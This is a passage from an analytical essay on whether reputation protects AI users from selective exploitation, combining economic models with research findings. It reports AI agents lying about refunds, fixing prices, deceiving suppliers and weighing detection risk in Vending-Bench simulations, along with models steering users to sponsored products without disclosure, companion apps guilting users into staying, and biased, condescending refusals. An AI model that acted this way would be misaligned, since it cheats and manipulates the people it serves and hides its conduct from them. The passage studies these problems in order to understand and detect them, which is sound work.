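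The provider can't escape this by making an effort every time. If users were certain that a profit-seeking provider would do so, they would learn nothing about its type from a bad answer. A bad answer then wouldn't affect its reputation, so it would have no reason to make the effort. (This argument applies to equilibria in which behaviour depends only on the current reputation, but the theorem covers the others as well.) But when users see effort directly, a single lapse reveals the provider's type, and the fear of this can keep it honest indefinitely.

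The result is compatible with the Fudenberg–Levine bound because, for a patient provider, the collapse may come so late that it hardly affects today's value. Cripps and colleagues suggest that a reputation lasts only if something keeps creating new doubt about the seller's type, which fits the earlier result about sellers whose type can change.

A sequel by the same economists, *Disappearing Private Reputations in Long-Run Relationships* (2004), extended the result to a single long-lived customer whose opinion the seller can't observe. This customer resembles someone who uses a chatbot every day. She too eventually learns what sort of provider she has, if good and bad treatment lead to measurably different results in her own record. Many users couldn't measure that difference, and a user who did would know only about her own case.

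In these models, a false reputation fails because the evidence keeps reaching the people who act on it. When chat histories are private, a provider that exploits a few percent of its users might keep a false reputation that even a noisy public record would eventually destroy.

### Does market reputation protect every user?

The case for relying on reputation alone can be set out in five premises:

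1. Exploitation comes to light.
2. Other users react when it does, and many of them leave.
3. The provider values their future custom more than the gain from exploitation.
4. Whoever or whatever decides how users fare responds to this threat.
5. A threat that protects users in general protects each group of users.

If all five hold, no user needs any protection beyond the market's. Each of them is sometimes true.

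Since each user sees only her own conversations, nobody may ever discover a pattern of bad treatment. Even if the truth comes out eventually, exploitation can still be profitable, as the example of a scandal once in eight years shows. If a scandal would ruin the company, though, a monthly risk of 0.01% is enough to make exploitation unprofitable. A deliberate scheme may well carry that risk, because employees who know about it might talk. But employees can't expose a trained model's bad treatment of a group if nobody at the company has noticed it.

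The reply also relies on the second premise, because the stakes are high only if unaffected users leave. They may feel sorry for the victims but stay, especially if the alternatives are worse or just as suspect. In reputation theory, though, they have a selfish reason to leave, because a provider that cheated someone has shown that it is not the honest type. The British share prices suggest that investors, at least, expect firms to suffer for harming their own customers. But the theory's honest type treats everyone alike, and users who already believe that a provider distinguishes between groups may learn from a scandal only how it treats the other group. The second premise is therefore most plausible when the exposed selection has no clear boundary, so that users can't assume they are safe.

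Whether a provider cares enough about the future depends partly on its finances. An established company with growing profits has a strong reason to protect its name, and much of the market consists of such companies. A failing company has little reason to, and its users may not know that it is failing. Even if such a company soon disappears, it can do a lot of harm in its last months. That is a serious gap for a companion app whose users are emotionally attached to it.

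The fourth premise is doubtful for a trained model because the threat of a scandal can affect the model only through the company. Fear of a scandal gives the company a reason to look for problems before outsiders find them. But it can also be a reason not to look, because test results showing a profitable pattern of bad treatment would make a later scandal much worse. Which reason is stronger depends largely on how likely outsiders are to find the pattern on their own. If they have little chance of finding it, the company may choose not to look.

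The last premise seems the weakest, because the provider can apply the condition to each group separately. Suppose two groups would each yield an extra profit of 1, with λ at 0.1 and δ at 0.99, so exploitation is profitable when the risk is below about 0.1% a month. Members of one group compare notes and write reviews, which puts their risk at 2%. Members of the other group keep to themselves, and their risk is 0.05%. The average risk is about ten times the threshold, but the provider can still profit by treating the first group well and exploiting the second.

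A provider can't always tell the two groups apart, though, which is the best argument that the market protects quiet users. If one in twenty of the supposedly quiet users belongs to the talkative group, the risk rises to about 0.15% and the scheme no longer pays. A lonely-looking account may belong to a journalist, or to someone whose daughter reads the chats. But this protects quiet users only as long as the provider is bad at identifying them, and it can use everyone's conversations to get better at it.

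## How AI systems have treated different users and counterparts

Researchers have found AI models that give some groups worse answers, put a sponsor's interest before the user's, or promise refunds and don't pay them. None of these findings shows a deployed system choosing its victims because nobody was watching them. The closest evidence comes from simulations in which models sometimes weigh the risk of getting caught, and from an experiment that varied whether a model expected others to see its choice.

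### Worse answers for some groups

Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024), in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, tested whether GPT-4, Claude Opus and Llama 3 8B answer the same question differently depending on who seems to be asking. The models answered 1,000 science exam questions and 817 questions about common misconceptions, all multiple-choice. Each question followed a short biography of the user, which varied in education, English proficiency and home country. For comparison, the models also answered the questions without a biography.

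On the questions about misconceptions, all three models were significantly less accurate for users with little education and for non-native English speakers. The drop was largest for users in both groups. On the science questions, the models did much better overall, and fewer of the gaps were significant. Claude still gave fewer correct answers to less educated users, while GPT-4's shortfall was small enough to be due to chance.

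Claude also refused to answer almost 11% of the questions from foreign users with little education, compared with 3.6% when the question came with no biography. GPT-4 and Llama refused these users no more often than anyone else. The researchers read the refusals and found condescending or mocking language in 44% of Claude's refusals to less educated users, some of it in imitation broken English. Claude declined one question because the terminology seemed "outside the scope of your life experiences in your small village".

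This behaviour meets two of the three conditions of selective exploitation. The users got less than the public would expect, since the same model answered the same questions correctly for other people, and the shortfall depended on their group. But the provider gained nothing obvious from a wrong answer. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suspect biased training data and the stage of training in which people rate a model's answers. Raters who know little about a subject may reward answers that confirm what they already believe, and the model may then learn to give less accurate answers to people who sound uninformed. Under either explanation, the model's behaviour doesn't depend on whether the user would notice.

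Real users rarely introduce themselves with a biography, and the researchers acknowledge that the biographies they used were partly caricatures. However, a chatbot with a memory can carry personal details from one conversation into the next. OpenAI's *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (2024) examined the simplest such detail, the user's first name, which ChatGPT can store and use in later chats. The study looked mainly for differences in answer quality and differences that perpetuate harmful stereotypes. It assumed that a subtle bias could reinforce stereotypes across hundreds of millions of users even if no single user detected it. Such a bias would vary with the user's group but bring the provider no evident gain.

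Both studies date from 2024, and companies have since replaced the models several times, so the figures may no longer apply. In most of the 2026 studies of how a user's background affects the way a model treats them, the model is selling something.

### Pressure to stay

Companion apps offer chatbots that act as friends or partners. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) tested how six of these apps, including Character.ai, Talkie and PolyBuzz, respond when a user says goodbye. A GPT model played the user and, after the companion had replied four times, sent a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now". The researchers collected 200 responses to these farewells from each app.

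Two people sorted the manipulative replies by hand into six tactics. Some replies implied that the AI companion would suffer if the user left. In others, the companion pressed the user with questions or carried on as if she had not said goodbye.

The study tested commercial apps, so it is more direct evidence about deployed products than most experiments in this field. Like the imagined companion app among the hard cases, these apps fall short of what users expect, and they gain from it if longer conversations earn them more. But the study doesn't show selection, because it compared apps and tactics rather than different kinds of user, and an app that makes everyone feel guilty about leaving is manipulative without being selective. To find out whether lonely people get more of this treatment, someone would have to repeat the test with simulated users who differ only in how lonely they seem.

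### Advice with a sponsor behind it

In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) varied the kind of user. They had 23 models act as a flight-booking assistant for a company that earned a commission from certain airlines. The instructions suggested that the assistant favour those airlines but did not order it to. A customer then asked for a flight, and the assistant could recommend either a sponsored one or a comparable one at roughly half the price. Details in the customer's message, such as her occupation, hinted at whether she was well off.

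Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the expensive flight more than half the time. On average, they recommended it to customers who seemed well off 64% of the time and to those who seemed poor 49% of the time. The gap was 62 percentage points for DeepSeek-R1 but only 2 for Claude 4.5 Opus, and three weaker models slightly favoured the richer customers.

At first sight, this is a system that overcharges the rich. But a model that cares about its customers might do the same, because an extra $700 hurts a rich person less. To separate the motives, Wu and colleagues ran the test again with exact figures for the customer's wealth and the company's commission, and fitted this equation to each model's choices:

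log-odds of recommending the sponsored flight = α − β × (extra price ÷ customer's wealth) + γ × commission.

Log-odds express a probability in a form that lets separate influences be added together. α is the model's general tendency to favour the sponsor, β is the weight it gives to the customer's money, and γ is the weight it gives to the company's. The extra $700 is 0.35% of the wealth of someone with $200,000 but 70% of the wealth of someone with $1,000, so a model with a large β treats the two very differently.

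Most of the models responded to the customer's wealth. They responded less consistently to the commission, although models that already recommended the sponsored flight nearly every time could hardly do so more often. The gap between rich and poor customers therefore seems to come more from consideration for poor customers than from targeting profitable ones.

Consideration for customers can't be the whole explanation, though. When customers could afford only the cheaper flight, the models still recommended the expensive one 21% of the time. When customers could afford neither, this rose to about 31%, even though the expensive ticket would put them further into debt. A model's recommendation may depend partly on whether a sale seems possible.

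In another test, the customer asked to book a particular flight that wasn't sponsored. When the models brought up a sponsored alternative anyway, they failed to disclose the sponsorship about 65% of the time on average. Claude 4.5 Opus left it out in nearly every case, although it had been among the least likely to recommend the sponsored flight in the first test. Poorer customers didn't always get the better deal. When two open models, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen 3 Next, reasoned before answering, they interrupted poorer customers with the sponsored option more often than richer ones (53% against 31% for Llama).

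*Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiments on ten open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, and two older OpenAI models. The open-weight models recommended the expensive flight 47% of the time on average, from 17% for Phi-4-mini to 81% for Qwen3.5-9B, and the gap between richer and poorer customers appeared again.

The exact percentages may be somewhat off, since both teams used another AI model to classify most of the answers. In an early version of the replication, the rate of sponsored recommendations came out at 4.7% only because the classifying model reached its word limit before giving a classification. Maier and colleagues fixed this and published their data. The general pattern is fairly credible because two teams found it using mostly different models.

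In these experiments, sponsored advice meets all three conditions. The company earns a commission, a customer who expects neutral advice gets something worse, and in most models the frequency depends on how wealthy the customer seems. This is the strongest evidence so far of selective exploitation by group. But the researchers wrote the sponsorship instructions themselves, and no real company earned anything. OpenAI began piloting ads in ChatGPT in January 2026, but neither team tested how those ads affect ChatGPT's advice.

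Both teams also tested whether models would promote payday loans to users who described money troubles. GPT-5.1 recommended the sponsored lenders 71% of the time. In the replication, the two OpenAI models promoted payday loans in all 200 trials, and the open-weight models did so in 96% of theirs. A program counted these cases by looking for the lenders' names and a few general terms, so it would also have counted a warning against payday loans. A check of 30 replies suggested that this was rare. The harm could be serious, but the test can't show that the models singled out users in financial distress, because it included no other users for comparison.

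The experiments also do not show that models choose whom to exploit based on how likely the user is to notice, though one result comes close. Maier and colleagues had the user add a short request for a neutral comparison table before the recommendation. This cut sponsored recommendations from 47% to 1% in the open-weight models and from 53% to 0% in the two OpenAI models. The models may treat a user better when she seems likely to check. A simpler explanation is that writing two prices side by side makes a model less likely to recommend the higher one. A tester could distinguish between these explanations by having the user mention that she will compare prices herself later, without asking for a table.

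Customers who know to ask for a table get better advice than those who don't. A provider could keep a biased assistant and lose little money, because few customers ask and the rest keep paying.

Wu and colleagues also tested a simple remedy, instructing the model to act only in the customer's interest. Many models then recommended the sponsored flight less often, but they usually didn't stop altogether. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini often still recommended it more than 90% of the time. A company worried about its reputation may therefore need to do more than change the instructions.

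### Refunds that never came

An AI agent that runs a business has to decide for itself how to treat its customers. Andon Labs, a company that tests such agents, publishes *Vending-Bench 2*, a benchmark in which a model runs a simulated vending-machine business for a year. Each model starts with $500, deals with suppliers who may try to cheat it, and is scored only on its final bank balance.

In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 set a record with an average balance of just over $8,000 across five runs, according to Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits*. Its instructions were to do "whatever it takes" to maximise that balance. When a simulated customer complained about an out-of-date Snickers bar, Opus 4.6 agreed to a refund, then reasoned that it could skip paying it "since every dollar matters", according to a Sky News story carried by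 Radio Royal.

The refund was $3.50, and the customer never got it. The website Claude World quotes more of the model's reasoning, in which it briefly considered that answering further emails might cost more than the refund. At the end of the year, the model listed "Refund Avoidance" among its successful strategies and credited it with saving hundreds of dollars.

Andon Labs reported in *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) that the later models Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview had, like Opus 4.6, lied about paying refunds.

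A customer who is promised a refund and doesn't get it has clearly been shortchanged, and the agent gained from this. The reports don't show that it chose which customers to cheat. Opus 4.6 seems to have avoided refunds as a general policy, and nothing in the published reasoning suggests that it paid the customers who seemed likely to make trouble and cheated the rest. The emails it worried about could have come from any unhappy customer. A test for selection would compare how often the agent pays customers who threaten to post a review with how often it pays those who just ask politely.

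Reputation also has little chance to work in this set-up, because the business is scheduled to end after a year and only the final balance counts. Even so, a few hundred dollars is a small part of an $8,000 balance, so Opus 4.6 could probably have paid the refunds and still set the record.

Newer models have varied. Opus 4.8, which Andon Labs tested in May 2026, showed none of the earlier deception, though it still fixed prices with competitors. It also earned much less, apparently because it lost money to fraudulent wholesalers, paid too much for stock and often left its machine nearly empty, rather than because it was honest.

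Andon Labs thought that when Opus 4.8 refused to act unethically, it did so mostly out of fear of the consequences, whereas older models had talked more about what was right. Before one price-fixing deal, Opus 4.8 considered whether it would "get reported for" it. It noted that the simulation had a tool for reporting unfair behaviour, decided that coordinating prices wasn't against the rules, and raised its prices by about a third.

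Its successor, Claude Fable 5, reasoned in a similar way about customers. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) quotes it as reasoning that it could skip a payment because the customers were only part of the simulation. It also lied to a supplier about a competing offer and formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of another business simulation, but refused to commit insurance fraud even when Andon Labs tried to make it. Andon Labs tentatively suggested that the model's limits depend more on how easily others could detect an act than on how much harm it does.

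If that were right, it would be the first sign in these simulations of the kind of strategy that worries reputation theorists. But the acts being compared also differ in other ways. Developers may have trained the model specifically against fraud, or it may have learned that fraud is always a crime while hard bargaining often isn't. A fairer test would keep the act the same and change only the chance of detection.

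Later models kept some of these habits. Claude Opus 5 ignored customer complaints that should have led to refunds, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*. In September 2026, all three models in Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) deceived their suppliers. GPT-6 Sol kept goods it hadn't paid for, and Grok 4.7 made it a written policy to hide duplicate shipments. This policy works only if the supplier doesn't notice its own mistake, so it exploits low observability. However, the supplier who loses is simulated, and the policy applies to any supplier that makes the mistake.

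These results are a poor guide to how the same models treat real customers. The models often realised that they were in a simulation and used this to justify what they did, and few companies would tell a shop assistant to do whatever it takes. In Sky News' *Claude Opus 4.6* (2026), the philosopher Henry Shevlin says that models usually go through further training before release to reinforce good behaviour, so users are less likely to encounter such scheming. His argument is weaker when a company puts a released model in charge of a business and rewards it only for profit.

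### When a model thinks others will see its choice

Some experiments keep the choice the same and change only whether later partners will learn of it. The vending-machine reports lack this comparison. Economists often study the question with a trust game, in which one player hands money to another, who can return a share or keep it all. *SODE* (Jung, Oh and colleagues, 2026) used the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other player gets nothing.

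The researchers tested five small open-weight models. In half of the trials, they told the model that future opponents could see its choice on a public record. In the other half, they told it that its choice would be anonymous and unrecorded. Each trial lasted a single round.

Three of the models were reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. They cooperated 11.6 percentage points more often when they thought their choice was public. The two non-reasoning models cooperated 3.9 points more often, though at some levels of the opponent's reputation they cooperated less. The opponent's reputation affected the reasoning models far more than their own did, since they cooperated 53 points more often with opponents who had a good reputation than with those who had a bad one.

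In private, the reasoning models sometimes defected more against opponents with a perfect reputation than against those with a slightly lower one, which more closely resembles exploitation. Jung and colleagues suggest that the models tend to exploit very trustworthy partners once the models' own reputation is safe. The deviation is small and occurs at one end of the reputation scale, so a larger experiment might not reproduce it.

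The experiment directly supports one part of the definition, since the models' behaviour depended on whether it could be observed. Defection also earned them more points whatever the opponent did. But an opponent in a game isn't a user seeking help and has no published standard of service to rely on, so there is no clear shortfall. Each trial also ended after one round, so the models were responding only to a sentence about reputation, with no future games at stake.

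An AI agent's discount factor, or how patiently it plays, may also depend partly on the wording of its instructions. In a separate test with 30 rounds, Jung and colleagues reminded the reasoning model Qwen3-8B that the best move in a single round may not give the highest total. The model's cooperation rate was higher with generous opponents than with exploitative ones, by 53 points without the reminder and 80 points with it.

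Nobody knows whether large deployed models respond to observability in the same way when they serve customers. Researchers could test this with a version of Vending-Bench that tells the agent some customers post complaints publicly and others never do, then compare the refunds each group receives. The test could even involve real customers. According to Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025), the company had by then installed seven physical vending machines in offices, with AI agents that set prices and took requests over Slack.

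## How private experience becomes public through reviews and word of mouth

Selective exploitation damages a provider's public reputation only if a victim notices it, blames the provider, tells other people and convinces them. Otherwise, the bad experience stays in her private history. Suppose that in a given month one victim in five notices that something is wrong, half of those blame the provider, and one in ten of those says so in public. Then only 1% of victims report it publicly, and readers still have to believe them.

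### From a bad answer to a public complaint

Noticing the exploitation is probably the hardest step, because a user never sees the answer she would otherwise have had. If she asks again, the same system may treat her the same way. She could ask from a friend's account, but few people would think of that unless they were already suspicious, and two answers often differ by chance.

Expertise helps users judge an AI's work. In spring 2026 many programmers complained that Claude Code had become worse, and Anthropic eventually traced the decline to three changes it had made. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline*, quotes Dave Kennedy, who runs the security company TrustedSec and whose team had measured a 47% drop in the quality of Claude's code. He warned that novice developers wouldn't catch the flaws. People often turn to a chatbot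 because they know little about a subject, which also makes it hard for them to judge the answer.

A user who does notice a bad answer can attribute it to her own wording, a hard question, or one of the chatbot's ordinary mistakes. The provider may encourage such innocent explanations. According to Nolan, Anthropic at first implied that nothing was wrong with Claude Code and that users were largely to blame. One engineer, a professional who knew the tool, complained that this sort of response makes people question the quality of their own work. Someone who asks a chatbot about her tenancy agreement once a year would probably doubt herself sooner.

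Telling others about a bad experience with an AI takes time and mostly benefits strangers. If the conversation was about debts, an illness or loneliness, the user would also have to reveal that to prove her point. The easiest way to complain doesn't reach the public. The "thumbs down" button in the Claude apps, for example, sends feedback to Anthropic. Companies need such feedback to find faults, but a dishonest one could also use it to learn which users complain and treat them better than the rest.

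Even a public complaint may convince nobody. Readers whose own answers are fine have little reason to think that a stranger's are worse. They know that chatbots make mistakes and that anyone can edit a screenshot. And a genuine transcript doesn't show what the chatbot would have told somebody else.

### What ratings leave out

Researchers have studied reporting mostly in online marketplaces, where they can count the buyers who leave a rating and those who don't. On eBay in the early 2000s, about 99% of ratings were positive. In *The Sound of Silence in Online Feedback*, Dellarocas and Wood (2006) used 51,062 rare-coin auctions held in 2002 to estimate how many buyers were really satisfied.

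Buyers and sellers could each rate the other as positive, neutral or negative, and Dellarocas and Wood treated silence as a fourth rating. They assumed that traders either reported honestly or said nothing. They then looked for the mixture of satisfaction and reporting habits that best explained how often each combination of ratings and silence occurred. Silence can carry information because it often accompanies trouble. By their counts, the buyer said nothing in 26% of the auctions in which the seller left a positive comment, and in about 70% of those in which the seller left a negative one. (Most of these unhappy sellers were complaining about buyers who never paid.)

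Their basic model gave these estimates for buyers:

| Buyer's experience | Share of buyers | Chance of leaving a rating |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfied | 81.5% | 82% |
| Mildly dissatisfied | 17.4% | 1.7% |
| Very dissatisfied | 1.1% | 41% |

In a more detailed model that also used the timing of the ratings, the estimated share of satisfied buyers was 79%. The 41% estimate is imprecise, ranging from 22% to 77%, but the mildly dissatisfied clearly reported least. Some dissatisfied buyers had misunderstood how eBay worked, so their dissatisfaction did not necessarily mean the seller was dishonest.

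If chatbot users behave similarly, mild exploitation is much safer for the provider than severe exploitation. At these rates, it would take about 50 very dissatisfied people to produce twenty ratings, but almost 1,200 mildly dissatisfied ones. Of the buyers' negative comments, 40% were about items that never arrived, whereas half of the neutral ones were about disappointing quality. A chatbot nearly always delivers something, so exploited users are more like the buyers whose coin was a little worse than described.

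Dissatisfied customers may also leave without complaining, as Nosko and Tadelis (2015) found eBay buyers often do after a bad purchase. *Reputation Inflation* (Filippas, Horton and Golden, 2020) reports that, in the same study, the median eBay seller had 100% positive ratings and a seller at the tenth percentile had 98.2%. When a chatbot user leaves quietly, the provider loses a customer, but other users learn nothing. The average rating may even rise, because the people who remain to give ratings are the ones the provider treated well. *Why do Online Product Reviews have a J-shaped Distribution?* finds that average product ratings also misstate quality, partly because of who buys the product and partly because of who bothers to review it.

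Readers can't easily interpret a lack of reviews. 360info points out that it may mean that nobody bought a product or that many people bought it and had nothing to say. For a popular chatbot, readers can rule out the first explanation, but they can't tell whether the users who left no review were content, were mildly annoyed or had stopped using it.

Dellarocas and Wood recommended that eBay publish the number of transactions without a rating, so that traders could take silence into account. The Robert H. Smith School of Business (2008) suggested that health insurers could use the same method, which estimates unreported dissatisfaction, to measure how satisfied patients are with their doctors. Insurers are well placed to do this because they know how many patients visited a doctor and left no feedback. With a chatbot, usually only the provider has that number. A deeper limit is that the method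 counts a victim as satisfied if she thinks her bad answer was a good one.

People who do leave ratings aren't always candid. Filippas and colleagues studied an online labour market where employers rate freelance workers. The share of workers with a perfect five-star rating rose from 33% to 85% in six years, but employers weren't that much happier. Employers who called a worker's output "terrible" gave an average of 1.4 stars in 2008 and 2.4 in 2015. The researchers attribute more than half of the rise in scores to employers lowering their standards.

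For a time, the platform also asked employers for a private rating that workers and future employers wouldn't see. Of the employers who said in private that they would definitely not hire the worker again, 28.4% gave four or more stars in public. Hardly any employers did the reverse. Workers couldn't retaliate with a bad rating, because the platform revealed both sides' public ratings at the same time. But employers may have feared angry messages or felt sorry for the workers. The platform later began publishing averages of the private ratings without showing who gave which score. These ratings then rose as well, which suggests that pity was at least part of the reason.

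Filippas and colleagues expect ratings to be less inflated where they are less personal, as on Amazon or Yelp. Few people would give a homework chatbot a higher rating out of pity, so for most AI services inflated scores are probably a smaller problem than users not leaving reviews. Companion apps may be an exception, because a user attached to her companion may be reluctant to harm it with a low rating.

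### When it takes twenty reports and when it takes one

The number of complaints that readers need before they believe them makes a great difference. Suppose each victim independently makes a public report with a probability of 1% in a given month. With n victims, the chance of at least one report is

1 − 0.99ⁿ.

If the public ignores scattered complaints and believes them only when there are 20 or more, the chance of exposure is instead

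1 − Σ C(n, k) × 0.01ᵏ × 0.99ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over k from 0 to 19,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k people out of n. The sum is the probability that 19 or fewer victims report.

| Number of victims | Exposure if it takes 20 reports | Exposure if one report is enough |
|---|---|---|
| **100** | practically zero | 63% |
| **500** | less than one in a million | 99% |
| **1,000** | 0.3% | over 99.9% |
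| **2,000** | 53% | practically certain |
| **3,000** | 98% | practically certain |

Five hundred victims make five reports on average. The number varies from month to month but almost never reaches the 20 that would cause a scandal, so the provider can exploit a group this size with very little risk. With 2,000 victims the average is 20, and the chance of a scandal is roughly even. With 3,000, a scandal is almost certain.

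A single complaint would be enough to expose the provider if it were a verifiable report, meaning one with evidence that others can check, such as an authenticated chat log. With verifiable reports, the monthly risk of exposure from 500 victims rises from under one in a million to 99%, and even 100 victims are more likely than not to expose the provider. By the pay-off condition, a patient provider would exploit the 500 without verifiable reports even if a scandal would destroy it, but would leave them alone with verifiable reports even if it would lose only 1% of its business.

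The example assumes that the public forgets each month's complaints before the next month begins. If complaints stay online and readers add them up, 500 victims who each have a 1% chance of reporting every month will make an average of 20 reports in four months. The chance of exposure is then 53%, the same as for 2,000 victims in one month. Exploitation of a small group therefore stays hidden only for a while, unless the complaints are so scattered that nobody connects them.

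Reports aren't fully independent either. One post that describes the problem well can lead other victims to recognise it and add their own stories, so complaints arrive in bursts. This makes a small group more likely to reach the threshold. The effect is weakest for people who keep to themselves and don't read such posts, and a provider that selects for low observability would pick those people.

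Authenticating chat logs helps expose some kinds of exploitation more than others. A customer with a chat log showing that she was promised a refund and a bank statement showing no payment has a complete case on her own. So does a user whose companion app made her feel guilty about logging off, at least if nobody expects such an app to do that. But an authentic log of a mediocre answer in Welsh shows only that the answer was mediocre. Showing that Welsh speakers get worse answers than other people also requires a verifiable log of an English answer to the same question, which the victim doesn't have.

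### Why size can protect a provider or endanger it

If a provider exploits a fixed share of its users, it becomes easier to catch as it grows. A company that exploits 5% of its 10,000 users has 500 victims, who would make about 5 reports a month, below the threshold of 20. With ten million users, the same share is 500,000 victims, who would make about 5,000 reports a month.

But a large provider could divide its victims into a hundred groups of 500 and give each group worse service in a different way. Together they would make about 500 reports a month, but only about five on each problem. If readers believe a complaint only when 20 people make the same one, the chance that any of the hundred schemes is exposed in a given month is about 0.003%. This threshold makes schemes that harm small groups harder to expose, and a large provider has more small groups to choose from.

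People who read complaints about a large service may also reasonably demand more evidence before they believe that something is wrong. Twenty complaints about a service with a thousand users are alarming, but a service with a hundred million users gets far more than that from ordinary errors and misunderstandings.

Verifiable reports reverse the advantage, because a single victim can damage the whole business. Suppose a provider earns $1 a month from each user and can earn another dollar by exploiting her. Each victim has a one-in-a-million chance each month of producing a verifiable report, and a scandal costs the provider a tenth of its future profit. With a discount factor of 0.99, that loss is worth 9.9 months of profit.

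For a provider with 10,000 users, a scandal costs $99,000, so each victim brings in a dollar and adds about ten cents of expected cost, which makes exploitation profitable. For a provider with a million users, the scandal costs $9.9 million, so each victim still brings in a dollar but adds $9.90 of expected cost, and exploitation loses money. If victims produced verifiable reports with the 1% probability used above, exploitation would be unprofitable even for a provider with as few as eleven users.

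This assumes that the scandal costs a provider the same share of its profit whatever its size. The provider with a million users would break even if proof of one victim drove away only about 1% of its business. A loss that small may well be more realistic, since the public might attribute a single case to error, and Armour and colleagues found smaller reputational losses for larger firms. If the share of business lost halves each time the provider's size doubles, large providers are at no disadvantage. Verifiable reports are therefore most dangerous to a large provider when one case is enough to make its other customers fear that they could be victims too.

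### Three bugs at Anthropic

The accidental faults in Claude in August and September 2025 are a useful test of these steps. The first fault, a routing error, began on August 5 and affected about 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4. Some users noticed quickly and complained. But Anthropic had trouble distinguishing the first reports from the usual variation in feedback, and it opened an investigation only in late August, after complaints had become more frequent and persistent.

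By then two more bugs had appeared. One occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions, and the other made the model pick the wrong words. On August 29 a routine change to how Anthropic distributed requests sent many more of them to the wrong servers. Negative reports spiked that day, but the company didn't immediately connect them with the change.

The reports also contradicted each other. Some users had a run of bad answers while others saw nothing unusual, and the chance of a bad answer depended on which service they used. Misrouting peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's cloud service, compared with 16% on Anthropic's own service. With the third bug, the same prompt could work on one attempt and fail on the next, so a user who repeated her question in front of a sceptical colleague might well have got a good answer.

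A fault in a small percentage of requests can affect a much larger percentage of users, because each user sends many requests. On September 9, in an update that Willison quoted the same day, Anthropic attributed the Sonnet 4 problem to a bug affecting "a small percentage" of requests. A figure published eight days later put the share of Claude Code users affected at about 30%.

Although Anthropic had every log, it didn't deploy a fix for the routing error until September 4, 30 days after the error began. Its tests missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Its privacy rules also limited when engineers could read conversations that users hadn't reported. The bug that produced foreign characters lasted only eight days. The company was already investigating by then, but it probably also helped that users could spot a stray Thai word in an English sentence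 without comparing it to another answer.

Reports did eventually reveal the faults, which counts in favour of word of mouth, but the conditions were favourable. The bugs affected users regardless of how likely they were to complain, and many of those users were programmers who talk to each other online. The company also says it wanted to find the cause. A provider that gave worse answers only to people unlikely to complain would have received fewer reports and had no reason to investigate them.

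The decline of Claude Code in spring 2026 went much the same way. Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort on March 4, then introduced a bug that made the model forget its earlier reasoning in sessions idle for more than an hour, and finally added an instruction to keep messages short. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, each change affected a different part of the traffic on a different schedule, so the result looked like broad, inconsistent decline. Anthropic's own staff were partly shielded from the forgetting bug because an unrelated display change suppressed it in most of their sessions. Anthropic explained the three changes on April 23, seven weeks after the first, and credited users who had sent feedback or posted specific, reproducible examples.

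Stella Laurenzo, a director of AI at the chipmaker AMD, came close to making a verifiable report when she published an analysis of more than 6,800 of her company's coding sessions with Claude. TechRadar reports that incidents in which Claude gave up early, dodged responsibility or asked for needless permission had risen from zero in early March to about ten a day. Few users have records like these. Her method also relied on comparing Claude's recent work with its earlier work. A group that had received worse answers from the first day would have found no such change in its records.

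Word of mouth can also spread blame for something a provider didn't do. Many users suspected that Anthropic was rationing computing power by making Claude worse. The company denied deliberately degrading its models, but Nolan found that the postmortem had done little to end the speculation, and some customers had already cancelled. Fortune (2026) had earlier linked the complaints to the lower default, which it described as a way to reduce the text the model processes. Anthropic said it lowered the default mainly to shorten waiting times, and outsiders can't tell which motive mattered more.

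Suspicion based on vague complaints is unfair to honest providers and also weakens deterrence. If users are likely to accuse a company of cheating whether or not it cheats, the company gains less by being honest. The extra risk of scandal that exploitation brings is what deters a provider, and complaints that fit a bug as well as a scheme add little to that extra risk.

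## Detecting worse treatment by pooling users' records

A user who has had three bad answers in a hundred conversations can't tell from those answers alone whether the provider treats her worse than other people. If 2% of ordinary conversations go badly, about a third of users who are treated properly will have at least three bad ones in a hundred. Pooling many users' private histories can reveal a pattern that no single history shows.

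### How many conversations a pool needs

Suppose that 2% of ordinary conversations go badly, but 3% of an exploited group's do. An investigator compares n conversations from the group with n from other users. She accepts a 5% chance of finding a difference where there is none, and she wants an 80% chance of finding this one, which statisticians call the power of the test. She needs

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²,

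where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates of bad outcomes. The values of z₁ and z₂ come from the normal distribution. For a 5% risk of a false alarm in either direction (a two-sided test), z₁ is 1.96, and for 80% power, z₂ is 0.84. The formula gives 7.85 × 0.0487 ÷ 0.0001, or about 3,800 conversations from each side.

If all conversations were independent, an investigator could detect the difference from 3,800 conversations, ten from each of 380 members of the group. But one person's conversations tend to resemble each other, so each adds less information. With a correlation of 0.1 between conversations by the same person, the investigator needs about 7,300.

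The formula divides by the square of the difference between the two rates, so diluting that difference greatly increases the number of conversations needed. Suppose the group makes up 1% of users and the records don't show who belongs to it. Exploitation then raises the average rate of bad outcomes from 2% to 2.01%. To detect that by comparing conversations from before and after the exploitation began, the investigator would need about 31 million from each period. Even then, a slight change in the questions people ask could explain the result. With group labels, she could instead draw about 230,000 conversations at random. About 2,300 of them would come from the group, which is enough because the comparison group is so large.

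Labels showing which group each user belongs to matter more than the size of the pool. Users who write in Welsh are easy to label from their conversations, but those who are lonely or never complain are harder to label. A provider could also select users by a prediction that nobody outside the company can see.

### Searching for an unknown group

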